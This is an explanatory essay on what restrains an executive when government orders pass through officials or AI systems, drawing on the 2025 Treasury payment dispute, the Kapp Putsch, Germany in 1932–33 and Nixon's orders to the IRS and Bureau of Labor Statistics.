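# Checks on centralised executive control of government AI systems

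## How government orders are carried out, by people and by software

The executive is the branch of government that carries out the law, and the word also refers to the person or group at its head, such as a president, prime minister or junta. These leaders do very little of the work themselves. Ministers, agency heads, clerks, soldiers and contractors carry out their orders, and at many points one of them can stop an order, slow it down or tell a journalist about it. Governments now give some of this work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which raises the question of what still restrains the executive when software does these jobs. A check is anything outside the order-giver's control that can stop, delay, expose or reverse an order.

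The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), whose account of bureaucracy most later writers start from, thought that every ruler depends on a staff. In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he argued that the staff obey partly because they think the ruler is legitimate and partly for material reward and social honour. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises his model of a bureaucracy as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound and impersonal body of public servants. Hierarchy and rules usually require the same thing of an official, but they conflict when a superior orders something that the rules forbid.

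### One order and the people who handled it

In January 2025, an order to stop certain payments passed through the US Treasury. Leaked emails and court filings document almost every step.

In *State of New York v. Donald J. Trump*, the federal judge Jeannette Vargas (2025) described how federal payments are normally made. An agency that owes money sends a payment file to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Treasury office that makes about 88% of federal payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. The bureau checks the file, compares it with a list of suspect payments and reports any doubts to the agency. The agency, which decides whether to pay, reviews the file again and certifies it, formally vouching for the payment. The Treasury then carries out the mechanical work of paying.

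On 20 January President Donald Trump ordered a re-evaluation of foreign aid. Four days later Daniel Katz, chief of staff to the incoming Treasury secretary, emailed the department to ask it to pause payment files from a health division of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The email reached David Lebryk, the acting secretary and a career official of more than 35 years. *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system*, by Polantz and Mattingly of CNN, describes the email exchange, citing a source. Lebryk replied that he did not believe the Treasury had legal authority to stop a payment that an agency had certified. He suggested that the State Department, which oversees USAID, rescind the payments itself. He also mentioned personal liability and copied in a Treasury lawyer. Tom Krause replied on behalf of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the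 cost-cutting body that Trump had set up on his first day in office. He advised Lebryk to consider "an equal alternative liability" for refusing. Lebryk left the following week.

Non-compliance is any failure to carry out an order as intended, including open refusal, resignation, delay, leaking and half-hearted execution. Several of these happened within two weeks. Lebryk objected, proposed an alternative and left. Two people told the AP news agency about the attempt, speaking anonymously because they feared retaliation. Their account undercut a Treasury letter assuring lawmakers that DOGE had "read-only" access to audit the payments.

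Lebryk's objection moved the decision to the office he had pointed to, the State Department, which had a better claim to make it, but the payments still stopped. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Power Over Spending*, the State Department paused USAID grants for 90 days on 26 January. The next day it decided to review USAID's files before they reached the Treasury. Vargas found that DOGE's work at the Treasury interrupted no USAID payment.

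Recipients could sue, and several non-profit groups did so on 10 February. In March the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to leave in place a judge's order to release nearly $2 billion, according to GZERO Media's *Supreme Court rules against Trump on foreign aid*. In September it let the government withhold nearly $4 billion, as Howe reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding*. An appeals court ruled on a parallel case about a wider spending freeze only on 16 March 2026, according to Dowling (2026) in *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit*. The judges upheld the block on the freeze but struck out the part that forced the government to pay out particular sums. The ACLJ, an advocacy group on the government's side, stressed the second point in *First Circuit Hands Important Win to Trump Administration*. Courts can reverse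 an order, but they do so slowly and in stages, and a charity that runs out of money in the meantime gains little from winning.

Elon Musk, the businessman who fronted DOGE, had the opposite complaint about the chain. Fortune (2025) quoted his claim that Treasury payment officers had orders to approve every payment, even to known fraudsters, and had never denied one. The division of labour that Vargas described partly explains this, since the agencies had the power to refuse payments. But it does not fully answer the complaint, because Krause could cite reports by Congress's own auditors on the government's weakness at identifying fraudulent payments.

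### Unlawful, unwise and unpopular orders

Lebryk argued that the Treasury lacked the power to stop foreign aid payments, not that foreign aid deserved the money. An order is unlawful if the giver has no legal power to give it, or if it would require the recipient to break the law. An order that wastes a lot of money or angers most of the electorate can still be lawful.

British practice formally separates these questions. The top civil servant in each department is its accounting officer, who answers directly to Parliament for spending. Guidance from the UK government (2023) sets this officer four tests: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. Regularity means that a proposal has a legal basis and the approval of Parliament and the Treasury, so a proposal can pass that test and still be poor value for money. If the minister wants to go ahead with a proposal that fails a test,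 the officer asks for a formal written direction. According to the UK government's *Ministerial Directions* page, there has been a presumption since 2011 that these directions will be published. The officer then carries out the direction, and the minister bears the responsibility. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that ministers give most directions for entirely legitimate reasons and that the procedure makes it clearer who is accountable. Civil Service World, a trade magazine, defends the procedure on the grounds that only a minister has a mandate from voters to take risks with public money.

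In his lecture on politics, Weber said that when a civil servant objects to an order that seems wrong and his superior still insists, the civil servant's honour lies in carrying it out "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". A politician's honour, by contrast, lies in a personal responsibility that nobody else can take over. Weber does not say in this passage what an official should do if the order is unlawful, rather than one that only seems wrong.

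Such an official often cannot be sure whether an order is lawful, and has to guess if they must act on the email that night. Katz asked for a pause "to the extent permitted by law", which left someone else to work out what the law permitted. Judges spent more than a year on the spending cases, and the Supreme Court split 5 to 4 when it first considered them.

### Why it matters that officials are people

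In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) give a bureaucracy two purposes. The first is legitimacy, by which they mean faithfully carrying out what elected legislators decide. The second is stewardship, or keeping the state stable and capable over the long run, whoever wins the next election. They argue that both purposes depend on moral agents, beings who can bear responsibility for what they do.

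Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which officials give up part of their freedom to act on their own convictions, and in return get security and little personal blame for decisions within the rules. Penalties help enforce this bargain because people mind losing rank, pay or liberty, and change their behaviour when threatened with such losses. An engineer can build a similar response into an AI system, but can just as easily delete it. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that nobody can hold such a system to account, and that identifiable humans must be responsible for its output.

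Officials also differ in their moral outlooks. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who holds that this variety keeps an agency steady. One clerk questions an instruction that another would accept, and a third reports it. Software that applies one disposition to every case removes that variety. Schmitz and Bryson warn that an agency without it may be much less able to resist even "legitimate" bouts of policy extremism.

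Schmitz and Bryson accept government use of AI under three conditions: clear and just human lines of accountability, staff who can verify that a system works correctly, and no AI where it would damage either legitimacy or stewardship. Their proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in a real agency. The first two conditions do more to establish who is accountable for a bad outcome than to give anyone the power to prevent it. Schmitz and Bryson partly concede this when they recommend checking whether a new government hostile to the population could quickly turn a well-designed system against constitutional aims.

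### Advice, signature and automated execution

The Treasury episode already involved software. From 31 January, the bureau and the DOGE team picked out incoming payment files from four further accounts that the foreign-aid order might cover. Career staff first searched for the files by hand, and then Marko Elez, an engineer on the DOGE team, helped to automate the search. On 7 February the process flagged four files. The State Department examined them and decided that the order did not apply, and the Treasury paid all four that day. Three days later, the State Department asked the Treasury to hold a fifth.

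The outcome for the four files depended on how much the software did. Some programs only advise. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) gives the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a machine-learning model to produce risk scores that support the screening of child-welfare cases. Other programs prepare a decision for an official to sign, as when an agency certifies a payment file; the official answers for the result and can refuse to sign. In automated execution, software carries an order through to its effect on people without an official deciding each case. If the Treasury's program had held files without an official's decision, four payments that the order did not cover would have stayed frozen until somebody complained.

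A signature can be a weak check, though, if the signer lacks the time, information or standing to refuse. Santoro, a professor of management, argues that a reviewer at the end of the process sees only results, after others have chosen the system's goals, data and trade-offs. His main illustration is an imaginary city, so it shows how this could happen but not how often. Schmitz and Bryson add that many users, including officials, trust a computer's output indiscriminately. They also use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not really control.

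### The same order with an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing records, rather than only giving advice. Its principal is the person or office it acts for. Suppose the January order had gone to an AI agent. An office near the president instructs it to hold every foreign-aid payment that does not fit a list of priorities. In one morning, the agent reads the incoming files, holds most of the payments, updates the accounts and writes to the recipients, and no official in Lebryk's position gets an email.

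People can still influence how government orders are carried out when software does the work, but they are different people. The first is the supplier, the company that provides the model or the systems built on it. Its training influences which instructions the model will follow, its contract can exclude certain uses, and it may be able to withdraw the service. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a company could use the threat of withdrawal to blackmail a government that cannot do without its system, and that the company might also go bankrupt or lose interest.

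Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on earlier research into government computing, observe that automation tends to move discretion from large numbers of front-line officials to a few designers and analysts. The office that writes the instructions gains most from this shift, since one sentence of instructions can then replace thousands of separate judgements.

The staff who run the system decide what it can reach, read its logs and can switch it off. The Treasury's handling of Elez illustrates this. The bureau issued him a monitored laptop, planned to give him read-only access to data, and supplied a copy of the source code that he could edit without touching the live systems. It later discovered that it had mistakenly given him permission to alter one of the databases, which he had opened once, under supervision.

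Courts are the last check because they review the effects of an order, and only when someone who can prove an injury sues. In the case before Vargas, nineteen states asked for a ban on any process, "whether automated or manual", for pausing payments outside the Treasury's statutory business. She barred the DOGE team from the confidential records, because the harm the states had shown was the exposure of their bank details, but she did not prohibit building such processes.

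In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a group of legal scholars expect AI to shift power towards the president, who would depend far less on staff. Human employees may fear prosecution under a later administration, and some leak information. AI agents would do neither by default, and could carry out an order before a judge had time to intervene. The scholars say, however, that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. Software could also make abuse easier to find, since it can log every step, but Schmitz and Bryson caution that digital systems do not guarantee such records. Somebody has to choose to keep them, and somebody outside the office that gave the order has to be able to read them.

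### Legal limits, secure jobs and refusal

The checks on an order fall into three groups, according to where the resistance comes from. Legal limits bind the order-giver directly, through a constitution, statutes and the courts that apply them. In the United States, for example, Congress controls spending. *Appropriations Presidentialism* (Lawrence, Pasachoff and Price, 2025) argues that the second Trump administration has weakened this limit by claiming central authority to delay or cancel spending without regard to settled legal understandings.

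Job security and professional duty affect how officials carry out orders. Weber (1922), in *Economy and Society*, noted that regular disciplinary procedures end a superior's arbitrary power over subordinates. The modern form is for-cause protection, a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. In his chapter *Bureaucracy*, Weber wrote that without job security, a ruler can replace awkward officials with others hoping for promotion, and that as a rule only officials with private means can afford to risk their posts.

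A whole institution or supplier can refuse to help carry out an order. In a small instance before Trump's inauguration, career Treasury officials turned down Krause's request to visit the payments office in Kansas City. When the government uses AI to carry out orders, the organisation that refuses can be a private company.

### Abuse and obstruction

Each of these checks can stop an abuse of power, but can also frustrate a government that voters chose. Weber wrote that a well-ordered bureaucracy works for anyone who gains control of it, so an occupying army need only replace the top officials and the rest will carry on. But he also described political masters as dilettantes facing experts. In one of his examples, Frederick the Great of Prussia decreed the abolition of serfdom, and his officials ignored the decrees as an amateur's passing ideas. Frederick was an unelected absolute monarch,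 but the officials who thwarted him were keeping peasants in bondage.

People who value bureaucratic friction worry about the occupied country, and an AI agent that serves any principal equally well makes that case worse. Others think officials already have too much power and see Frederick's clerks as the warning, so they believe software that does what an elected government asks would fix a democratic defect. The scholars in Lawfare accept that reasonable people differ about how much friction is appropriate, and they disagree among themselves about how far government should use AI.

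Schmitz and Bryson say that most public bodies are inefficient enough to become more responsive and more stable at the same time, so they should rarely have to trade one for the other. That is plausible for record-keeping or the speed of routine work. It does not help with a single disputed order, because a Treasury official is either allowed to delay the minister's instruction or not.

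## Germany's civil service in 1920 and 1933

Weber expected a bureaucracy to keep working for anyone who gained control of it. In March 1920, rebel troops seized the government quarter in Berlin, and most senior officials there refused to work for the leaders the troops brought with them. In 1933, however, most of the same civil service worked for Adolf Hitler.

Germany had been a republic, usually called the Weimar Republic, since a revolution in November 1918. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army, the Reichswehr, to 100,000 men. Early in 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered two of the strongest Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers, to disband. One was a brigade of about 5,000 men under the naval officer Hermann Ehrhardt, camped just outside Berlin. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops in and around the capital, refused to give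 it up. On 10 March he demanded that President Friedrich Ebert keep the brigades, call elections and put him in charge of the army. Noske suspended him the next day. Lüttwitz then sent Ehrhardt's brigade to Berlin and told Wolfgang Kapp, the head of East Prussia's agricultural credit banks, to be ready to take over as chancellor. This attempted coup is known as the Kapp Putsch.

### Five days in March 1920

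During the night of 12 March, Noske asked his generals to defend the government. Arnold Brecht, an official in the Chancellery, arrived as the cabinet meeting broke up. He recalled in his memoirs (*Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*) that every general except Walther Reinhardt had advised against fighting. Hans von Seeckt, a senior general, argued that the army does not shoot at the army. The armed police would not fight either, according to a centenary newspaper article, *Vor 100 Jahren probten Rechtsextremisten den Staatsstreich in Berlin* (Conrad, 2020). Most of the cabinet fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. Before leaving, the government's press chief gave Brecht a call for a general strike with the names of the Social Democratic ministers on it, and Brecht passed it to the newspapers.

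Kapp arrived at the Chancellery at about 7 a.m. on Saturday 13 March 1920. The most senior official there, State Secretary Albert, asked on what authority he was acting. Kapp replied that it was "the right of 9 November 1918", meaning that the republic's founders had also taken power by revolution. Albert turned his back and walked out through the garden.

Another of Kapp's men, accompanied by two soldiers carrying hand grenades, asked Brecht whether he would work for the new chancellor. Brecht said that he recognised only Gustav Bauer as chancellor and had sworn an oath to the constitution. The man answered that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the Kaiser and had then worked for Ebert. Brecht replied that in 1918 the Kaiser's last chancellor, Prince Max, had told officials to work for Ebert, but Ebert and Bauer had told nobody to work for Kapp. He then left with the Chancellery's official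 stamps in his overcoat, because he remembered how unconvincing the revolutionaries' first decrees had looked without them.

The main trade union federation backed the strike that afternoon. *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021), a history published by a foundation close to the Social Democrats, reports that the strike was mainly in Berlin on Sunday 14 March. By Monday it covered the whole country, and 12 million people had stopped work. Trains and trams did not run, nobody delivered post or connected telephone calls, and factories and government offices closed. Berlin had no electricity, gas or water, according to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents. The Reichsbank, the central bank, refused to pay out wages for the rebel soldiers.

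Kapp offered the unions a place in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, turned him down, Kapp threatened to have strike leaders and pickets shot. Freikorps soldiers fired on strikers in several towns, but the strike held. Many members of the German Civil Servants' Federation had already stopped work when it joined the strike call. Schneider dates its decision to Tuesday 16 March, although Conrad has the officials' unions joining two days earlier.

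Kapp gave up on 17 March, and Lüttwitz soon after. As Ehrhardt's brigade marched out of Berlin the next day, its men fired machine guns at a jeering crowd and killed twelve people. Conrad puts the deaths in Berlin at about 200 and cites the historian Klaus Gietinger's estimate of at least 2,500 across Germany. Many of those died after Kapp had gone, when the army put down an armed workers' uprising in the Ruhr.

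### Who cooperated with Kapp

The refusal was far from universal. *The Kapp Putsch and the Working Class*, by the historian Arthur Rosenberg, divides Germany during the putsch into five zones. Kapp mostly prevailed east of the Elbe. Württemberg, Baden, Hesse and the North Sea districts still recognised the old government, and armed workers won control of the industrial Rhineland and Westphalia. In central Germany no side dominated. In Bavaria a separate military revolt forced out the Social Democratic state government, but its successor avoided siding with Kapp.

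According to Schneider, the east was also the only region where significant numbers of officials abandoned the elected government. After the putsch, the state of Prussia, which covered more than half of Germany, removed three provincial governors, three district presidents and 88 county administrators for their willingness to follow Kapp. These officials had run local government in a large part of the countryside.

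Even in Berlin, some officials avoided committing to either side. Otto Meissner, who had just joined Ebert's office, drove to Stuttgart with letters of recommendation from both sides and showed whichever one suited the men who stopped his car. Brecht tells this as a funny story, because Meissner once handed the Kapp letter to some Communists. Meissner later ran the president's office under Ebert, his successor Paul von Hindenburg, and Hitler.

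### Why the putsch failed

Brecht gave equal weight to three causes of the putsch's failure: the shallowness of the venture, the resistance of the workers, and the loyalty of most state secretaries, the top officials in the ministries. He was a senior official himself and wrote more than forty years later, so he had reason to think well of his colleagues. Historians with no such stake still give the officials some of the credit. Feldman (1971), in *Big Business and the Kapp Putsch*, wrote that the bureaucracy's refusal and the general strike together doomed Kapp, and criticised the standard German study of the putsch for underrating the strike. *March 1920*, a timeline from the association Weimarer Republik that draws on the historian Eberhard Kolb, puts the strike and the workers' resistance first. It credits the ministries with a "wait-and-see" strategy, a weaker claim than Brecht's claim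 of loyalty. Rosenberg attributes the collapse almost entirely to the workers.

The officials' effect is hard to separate from the strike's, since many of the strikers were officials. The eastern provinces offer a comparison, because many officials there cooperated with Kapp. Rosenberg says that the strike caused Kapp's administration great difficulties even there, but that Kapp mostly kept the upper hand. This suggests that a strike without the officials' help could obstruct him, but might not have removed him so quickly. The comparison is only a rough one, because the army commanders in the east had also accepted Kapp.

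The officials acted before the strike began. Albert and Brecht walked out on Saturday morning, before most Berliners knew anything had happened. Their refusal left Kapp without people who could draft, stamp and send out orders, and the strike then stopped the services that any orders would have relied on.

The plotters' divisions and poor preparation also helped their opponents. Feldman describes a small circle of unemployed reactionary officials, disgruntled officers and military adventurers with different aims. Kapp wanted to change the constitution, while Lüttwitz wanted a cabinet of experts, new elections and a larger army. Their chief organiser, Waldemar Pabst, had panicked and left Berlin when Noske issued a warrant for his arrest. A better-prepared group might have lasted longer against the same resistance.

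Refusal can also help a coup. Seeckt and the other generals declined to defend the lawful government, which let Ehrhardt's men into Berlin without a fight. Ebert's new government then made Seeckt head of the army.

The courts were lenient. Körner (2023) explains in *Kapp Putsch* that prosecutors limited the charge of high treason to three men who were still in Berlin, partly to calm the political situation. Only Traugott von Jagow, Kapp's interior minister, went to prison. The judges gave him the minimum sentence of five years and counted his "selfless love of the fatherland" in his favour.

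According to Schneider, the republic's enemies concluded that they should wear it down from within rather than attempt another open coup, and the failure of Hitler's putsch in Munich in 1923 confirmed this. In 1928 the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels wrote openly that his party was entering parliament to arm itself with democracy's own weapons.

### The takeover of Prussia in July 1932

Prussia's Social Democratic ministers, Otto Braun and Carl Severing, drew a different conclusion from 1920 and spent the next decade appointing supporters of the republic to senior posts. By 1932 Prussia had Germany's most republican administration and its largest police force. Braun's coalition lost its majority in the state election that April, but his ministers stayed on as caretakers because no other coalition could form a government.

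On 20 July 1932 President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that removed Prussia's government and made the chancellor, Franz von Papen, Reich commissioner for the state. A second decree that day gave executive power there to the defence minister and restricted basic rights. Papen argued that Prussia had no workable majority and could not keep order, but his real hope was for an authoritarian state and eventually a restored monarchy.

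No general strike followed, and the Prussian police did not resist. With more than five million people out of work, union leaders doubted that a strike could hold. Braun's ministers went to court instead, and Brecht argued Prussia's case. In October the constitutional court ruled that the commissioner could run Prussia temporarily, but that Braun's ministers could still represent it in the Reichsrat, the upper chamber where the states voted on national laws. By then Papen had replaced many of the republican governors and police chiefs, which was easy because Prussian law let the government retire officials in such political posts at any time.

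With hindsight this was a warning, because officials who had refused orders from Kapp accepted them from a commissioner acting under a presidential decree. But in 1920 a lawful government in Stuttgart wanted Berlin police officers to refuse. In July 1932 the Prussian ministers chose to sue and asked no one to disobey, so an officer had only the decree and a pending court case to go by.

### Legal form in 1933

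Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Brecht, who had reminded the new chancellor of his duty to the constitution, lost his post within days and emigrated to the United States that November.

The new government then expanded its legal powers in steps. On 28 February, the day after a fire in the building of the Reichstag, the German parliament, Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and protection from arbitrary arrest. On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution.

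The procedure used to pass the Enabling Act only looked lawful. The act needed a two-thirds majority because it changed the constitution, but the police had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers lined the chamber during the vote. It also needed the approval of the Reichsrat, where the government's own appointees now cast votes that the court had reserved for Braun's ministers. Officials had strong arguments for challenging the act, but those who preferred not to look closely could point to a presidential signature, a recorded vote and a text in the official gazette.

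Two weeks later the cabinet used its new power against the civil service. The constitution protected officials' tenure and their acquired rights. The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, dated 7 April 1933, allowed the government to dismiss them even where existing law gave no grounds. It covered four main groups:

- officials appointed since the 1918 revolution without the usual training;
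- officials "not of Aryan descent", chiefly Jews, although it exempted front-line veterans of the First World War, people in post since August 1914, and those who had lost a father or son in that war;
- officials whose past politics cast doubt on their unreserved support for the national state;
- anyone whom the government wanted to retire in order to simplify the administration.

The law also barred dismissed officials from appealing to the courts. The cabinet had used a single statute to remove the protection against dismissal without cause that might have let officials refuse an order and keep their jobs.

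The usual estimates are that the government dismissed only 1 to 2% of the whole service. The share was much higher among senior officials, especially in Prussia, where the government dismissed about 12.5% of senior administrators on racial or political grounds and demoted, transferred or retired another 15.5% under other clauses. In the other states it dismissed about 4.5% of senior officials on racial or political grounds. Prussia's share was higher because Braun and Severing had appointed many republicans there. The Prussian dismissals came on top of Papen's removals the year before.

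### Why most officials stayed

Brecht himself attributed the difference to legality. In 1920 Kapp rose against the constitutional president, while in 1932 and 1933 the president himself appointed the new chancellors, including Hitler. Brecht wrote that most ministry officials supported the president both times. This is consistent with his answer to the man with the grenades, which depended on who had told officials to work for whom.

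The explanation is also rather flattering to the officials, since it presents their compliance as loyalty to the constitution. Historians add less creditable motives. Many senior officials had begun their careers under the Kaiser and had never much liked parliamentary government. Emergency decrees had cut their pay several times since 1930. The April law was named for the restoration of their profession, which appealed to those who resented the republic's party appointments. Others wanted promotion, and so many Germans, including officials, applied to join the Nazi party that spring that it suspended admissions on 1 May. Officials also knew that the police and stormtroopers were beating and locking up the government's opponents.

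Fear of the April law cannot fully explain why officials complied, because they had served Hitler's government for nearly ten weeks before the law was enacted. Most of them also never faced a choice as clear as Brecht's. Tax offices, courts and post offices kept applying mostly familiar rules, and the new measures came as numbered laws and circulars.

The workers did not strike in 1933 either. Schneider blames mass unemployment, the split between Social Democrats and Communists, weaker unions and resignation in the face of an opponent with mass support. The Nazis had won 43.9% of the vote in March, whereas Kapp had hardly any popular following. So much had changed since 1920 that nobody can say how far legal form alone explains the officials' behaviour, and two episodes are little evidence of how often officials refuse in general. Still, the same institution refused to serve an openly illegal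 government and later served one that had legal form and had purged its opponents.

In August 1934, after Hindenburg's death, another law changed the officials' oath, and Brecht's former colleagues swore loyalty and obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. Brecht had refused Kapp in 1920 because he had sworn to uphold the constitution.

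## Nixon's orders to his own officials, 1971 to 1974

Richard Nixon, US president from 1969 to 1974, was elected and held office lawfully. His officials therefore could not object, as Brecht could to Kapp's man, that nobody with lawful authority had asked them to work for him. They could object only to particular orders, which some officials did while others carried the orders out.

These orders are unusually well documented because of the Watergate scandal. In June 1972, burglars working for Nixon's re-election committee broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in Washington. Nixon joined the cover-up. The investigators who uncovered it also obtained tapes of his conversations and took sworn statements about many other things his staff had asked officials to do.

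### The list of McGovern supporters

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes and can audit anyone's returns. Nixon said on tape that he wanted a commissioner who would go after his enemies and leave his friends alone, according to Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997). He had a grievance against the IRS, which had audited him in 1963 under a Democratic president.

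Randolph Thrower, the IRS commissioner until 1971, had already resisted. His affidavit appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974), part of the evidence for Nixon's impeachment. In November 1970 the White House wanted to put John Caulfield, one of its security aides, in charge of an IRS enforcement branch. Thrower said he would resign if that happened, and the White House dropped the idea. Two months later he asked to see Nixon to warn him about political influence on the IRS. Nixon declined to meet him, and Thrower resigned, which let Nixon choose a new commissioner.

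Nixon chose Johnnie Walters as IRS commissioner. Walters later said that he did not know what Nixon expected until he was in the job. He soon disappointed the White House. A 1971 briefing paper, now in a UNC Libraries exhibition, includes complaints that the White House could not "stimulate audits" and that Walters "must be more responsive".

On 11 September 1972, eight weeks before the presidential election, the White House counsel John Dean gave Walters a list of people to investigate. TIME's *More Evidence* put the number at 579, all of them staff or donors of Nixon's Democratic opponent, George McGovern. Dean hoped the IRS could do this without causing "ripples". Walters replied that it would be disastrous and would make Watergate look like a "Sunday school picnic". Two days later he showed the list to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters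 locked it in his office safe. About two weeks later Dean telephoned to ask whether the IRS could investigate 50, 60 or 70 of the people on the list. Walters consulted Shultz, and they again agreed to do nothing.

Nixon knew about the request within days. On 15 September Dean warned him that Shultz might come to see him about it, according to a tape transcript from the Nixon Library. Tax Notes quotes Dean telling Nixon in the same meeting that Walters had been "a disappointment". But neither Walters nor Shultz lost his job over it. A congressional staff investigation in 1973 found no evidence that White House pressure had led the IRS to screen the returns of anyone on the list.

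Dean could not easily bypass Walters. Auditing hundreds of people takes a large staff and a commissioner willing to assign the work, and Dean wanted to avoid attention. Shultz also shielded Walters from the White House. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, later complained to Senate investigators that "George wouldn't let me at him".

### Targets the IRS did pursue

The refusal was less complete in the case of Lawrence O'Brien, chairman of the Democratic National Committee. The IRS had found that the businessman Howard Hughes's organisation had paid O'Brien substantial sums. IRS policy that year was to postpone sensitive interviews until after the election where possible. Walters told the House Judiciary Committee that the IRS needed to interview O'Brien anyway, but probably would not have done so before the election without Ehrlichman's inquiries. Agents interviewed O'Brien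 in August. When Walters reported that O'Brien's returns were in order and the matter was closed, Ehrlichman accused him of "foot dragging tactics", and Walters told Shultz he was willing to give up his job at any time.

Ehrlichman said that the IRS was auditing Republicans while finding excuses not to audit O'Brien. If so, he had a fair complaint about biased officials, but he also testified that he had wanted the IRS to find something and send O'Brien to jail before the election.

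Other requests bypassed the commissioner. Caulfield testified that Vernon Acree, an assistant commissioner, gave him tax information about the evangelist Billy Graham, the actor John Wayne and others. He also said Acree arranged for an anonymous letter to prompt an audit of Robert Greene, a reporter who had written about a friend of Nixon's. The IRS never audited Greene. New York State did, but congressional staff believed this was unconnected. When Dean asked for audits of three or four more people, Caulfield and Acree privately decided not to arrange them.

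The IRS also had its own unit for investigating political activists, the Special Service Staff. Senators on the Church Committee, which investigated abuses by intelligence agencies, heard in 1975 that the unit had listed about 8,000 people and 3,000 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the American Library Association, the Conservative Book Club and the University of North Carolina. The unit was already investigating the political activities of tax-exempt groups in 1970, when Thrower was commissioner. That year a White House aide passed its report to Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. The unit kept working under Walters, who refused to act on Dean's list. Walters's successor, Donald Alexander, abolished it shortly after taking over in 1973.

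The Church Committee's final report gave a legal reason for this poor record. No statute meaningfully limited the general intelligence the IRS could gather, so officials had little basis for resisting pressure. The committee added that the IRS "did not always attempt to resist". Such pressure predated Nixon's presidency. In 1961 the IRS checked 22 groups it considered extremist, and in 1963 it added 25 more, although it told the Church Committee that the later unit was not an extension of that work.

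Dean's request was easier to recognise as improper than the Special Service Staff's work, because it came from one campaign just before an election and named the other campaign's supporters. The Staff built up its files over several years as part of the agency's ordinary work, and nobody had to decide at any one point whether to take part.

### The count at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

In June 1971 US unemployment fell from 6.2% to 5.6%. Harold Goldstein, a career official at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), said that he could not yet tell how much of the fall was a statistical effect. This infuriated Nixon, according to the Miller Center's *President Nixon on Jews in the government*. On 3 July Nixon told Haldeman to have Fred Malek, the White House personnel chief, look into Jews in the federal government.

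Memos from the White House (1971) record the order and Malek's compliance almost day by day. On 26 July Haldeman asked for a "demographic breakdown" of the bureau's key people by the end of the next day. Malek replied on time. His staff had checked the politics of 35 officials and found 25 Democrats and one Republican. He also reported that 13 of the 35 "fit the other demographic criterion", a phrase he used instead of "Jewish". Three days later one of his aides sent a chart of the bureau's 52 senior posts, arranged by rank, which showed 19 "ethnics".

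In an oral history for the Nixon Library, quoted in Slate's *Malek Talks* (2011), Malek called Nixon's order "a weird request". He said Nixon thought a small group of Jewish Democrats was distorting the figures to hurt him, but Malek knew of nobody else who believed this. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported Malek's claim that he had ignored several demands before writing the memo.

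Job security only partly protected the officials. Malek advised Haldeman that Goldstein, as a career official, "cannot be terminated" but could be moved to a post of equal grade. In September he reported that Goldstein and two other Jewish officials, Peter Henle and Leon Greenberg, would be transferred, according to the St. Louis Jewish Light's *Malek apology questioned*. The article contrasts this with Malek's 1988 statement that he had taken no part in moving anyone. The Nixon Library's *Frederic V. Malek* counts two demotions.

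Geoffrey Moore, the bureau's commissioner, was harder to remove. His term ran until 1973, but Dean had advised that the president could remove him sooner, and the Justice Department agreed. In December Malek nevertheless advised Nixon not to fire him, because doing so would support the charge that Nixon was politicising the bureau and make it harder to get the Senate to confirm a successor. Shultz, then budget director, also worried about the Senate and preferred to leave Moore in place. The risk of bad press and a difficult confirmation therefore protected Moore more than his fixed term did.

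Counting Jewish civil servants cannot be justified by a president's reasonable claim to want loyal people in political posts, though that claim partly covers Malek's plan for Moore. The count needed only Malek, a few aides and a staff list, and neither Malek nor the aides refused or told the press. It became public 17 years later, when reporters found the memo in Nixon's archives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP Official Drew Up List on Jews* (1988). Malek then resigned as deputy chairman of the Republican National Committee, but the exposure came too late to help anyone the White House had moved.

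### The dismissal of Archibald Cox

In May 1973 Nixon's new attorney general, Elliot Richardson, appointed the Harvard law professor Archibald Cox as special prosecutor to investigate Watergate. The Senate had wanted guarantees of Cox's independence before it would confirm Richardson. A Justice Department regulation therefore gave the special prosecutor a form of for-cause protection, under which nobody could remove him "except for extraordinary improprieties on his part".

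That July a former White House aide told a Senate committee that Nixon recorded his own conversations. Cox demanded some of the tapes, and the courts ordered Nixon to produce them. When Cox insisted that he comply, Nixon told Richardson to dismiss him. On Saturday 20 October Richardson resigned rather than do it. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the solicitor general, who normally argued the government's cases in the Supreme Court, was third in line. He became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox the same day in a two-sentence letter.

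Bork thought that Nixon was entitled to give the order and that somebody would eventually carry it out. He considered resigning afterwards, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay so that the department would still have a leader. Their own objection rested partly on a personal promise to the Senate to protect Cox, which Bork had not made.

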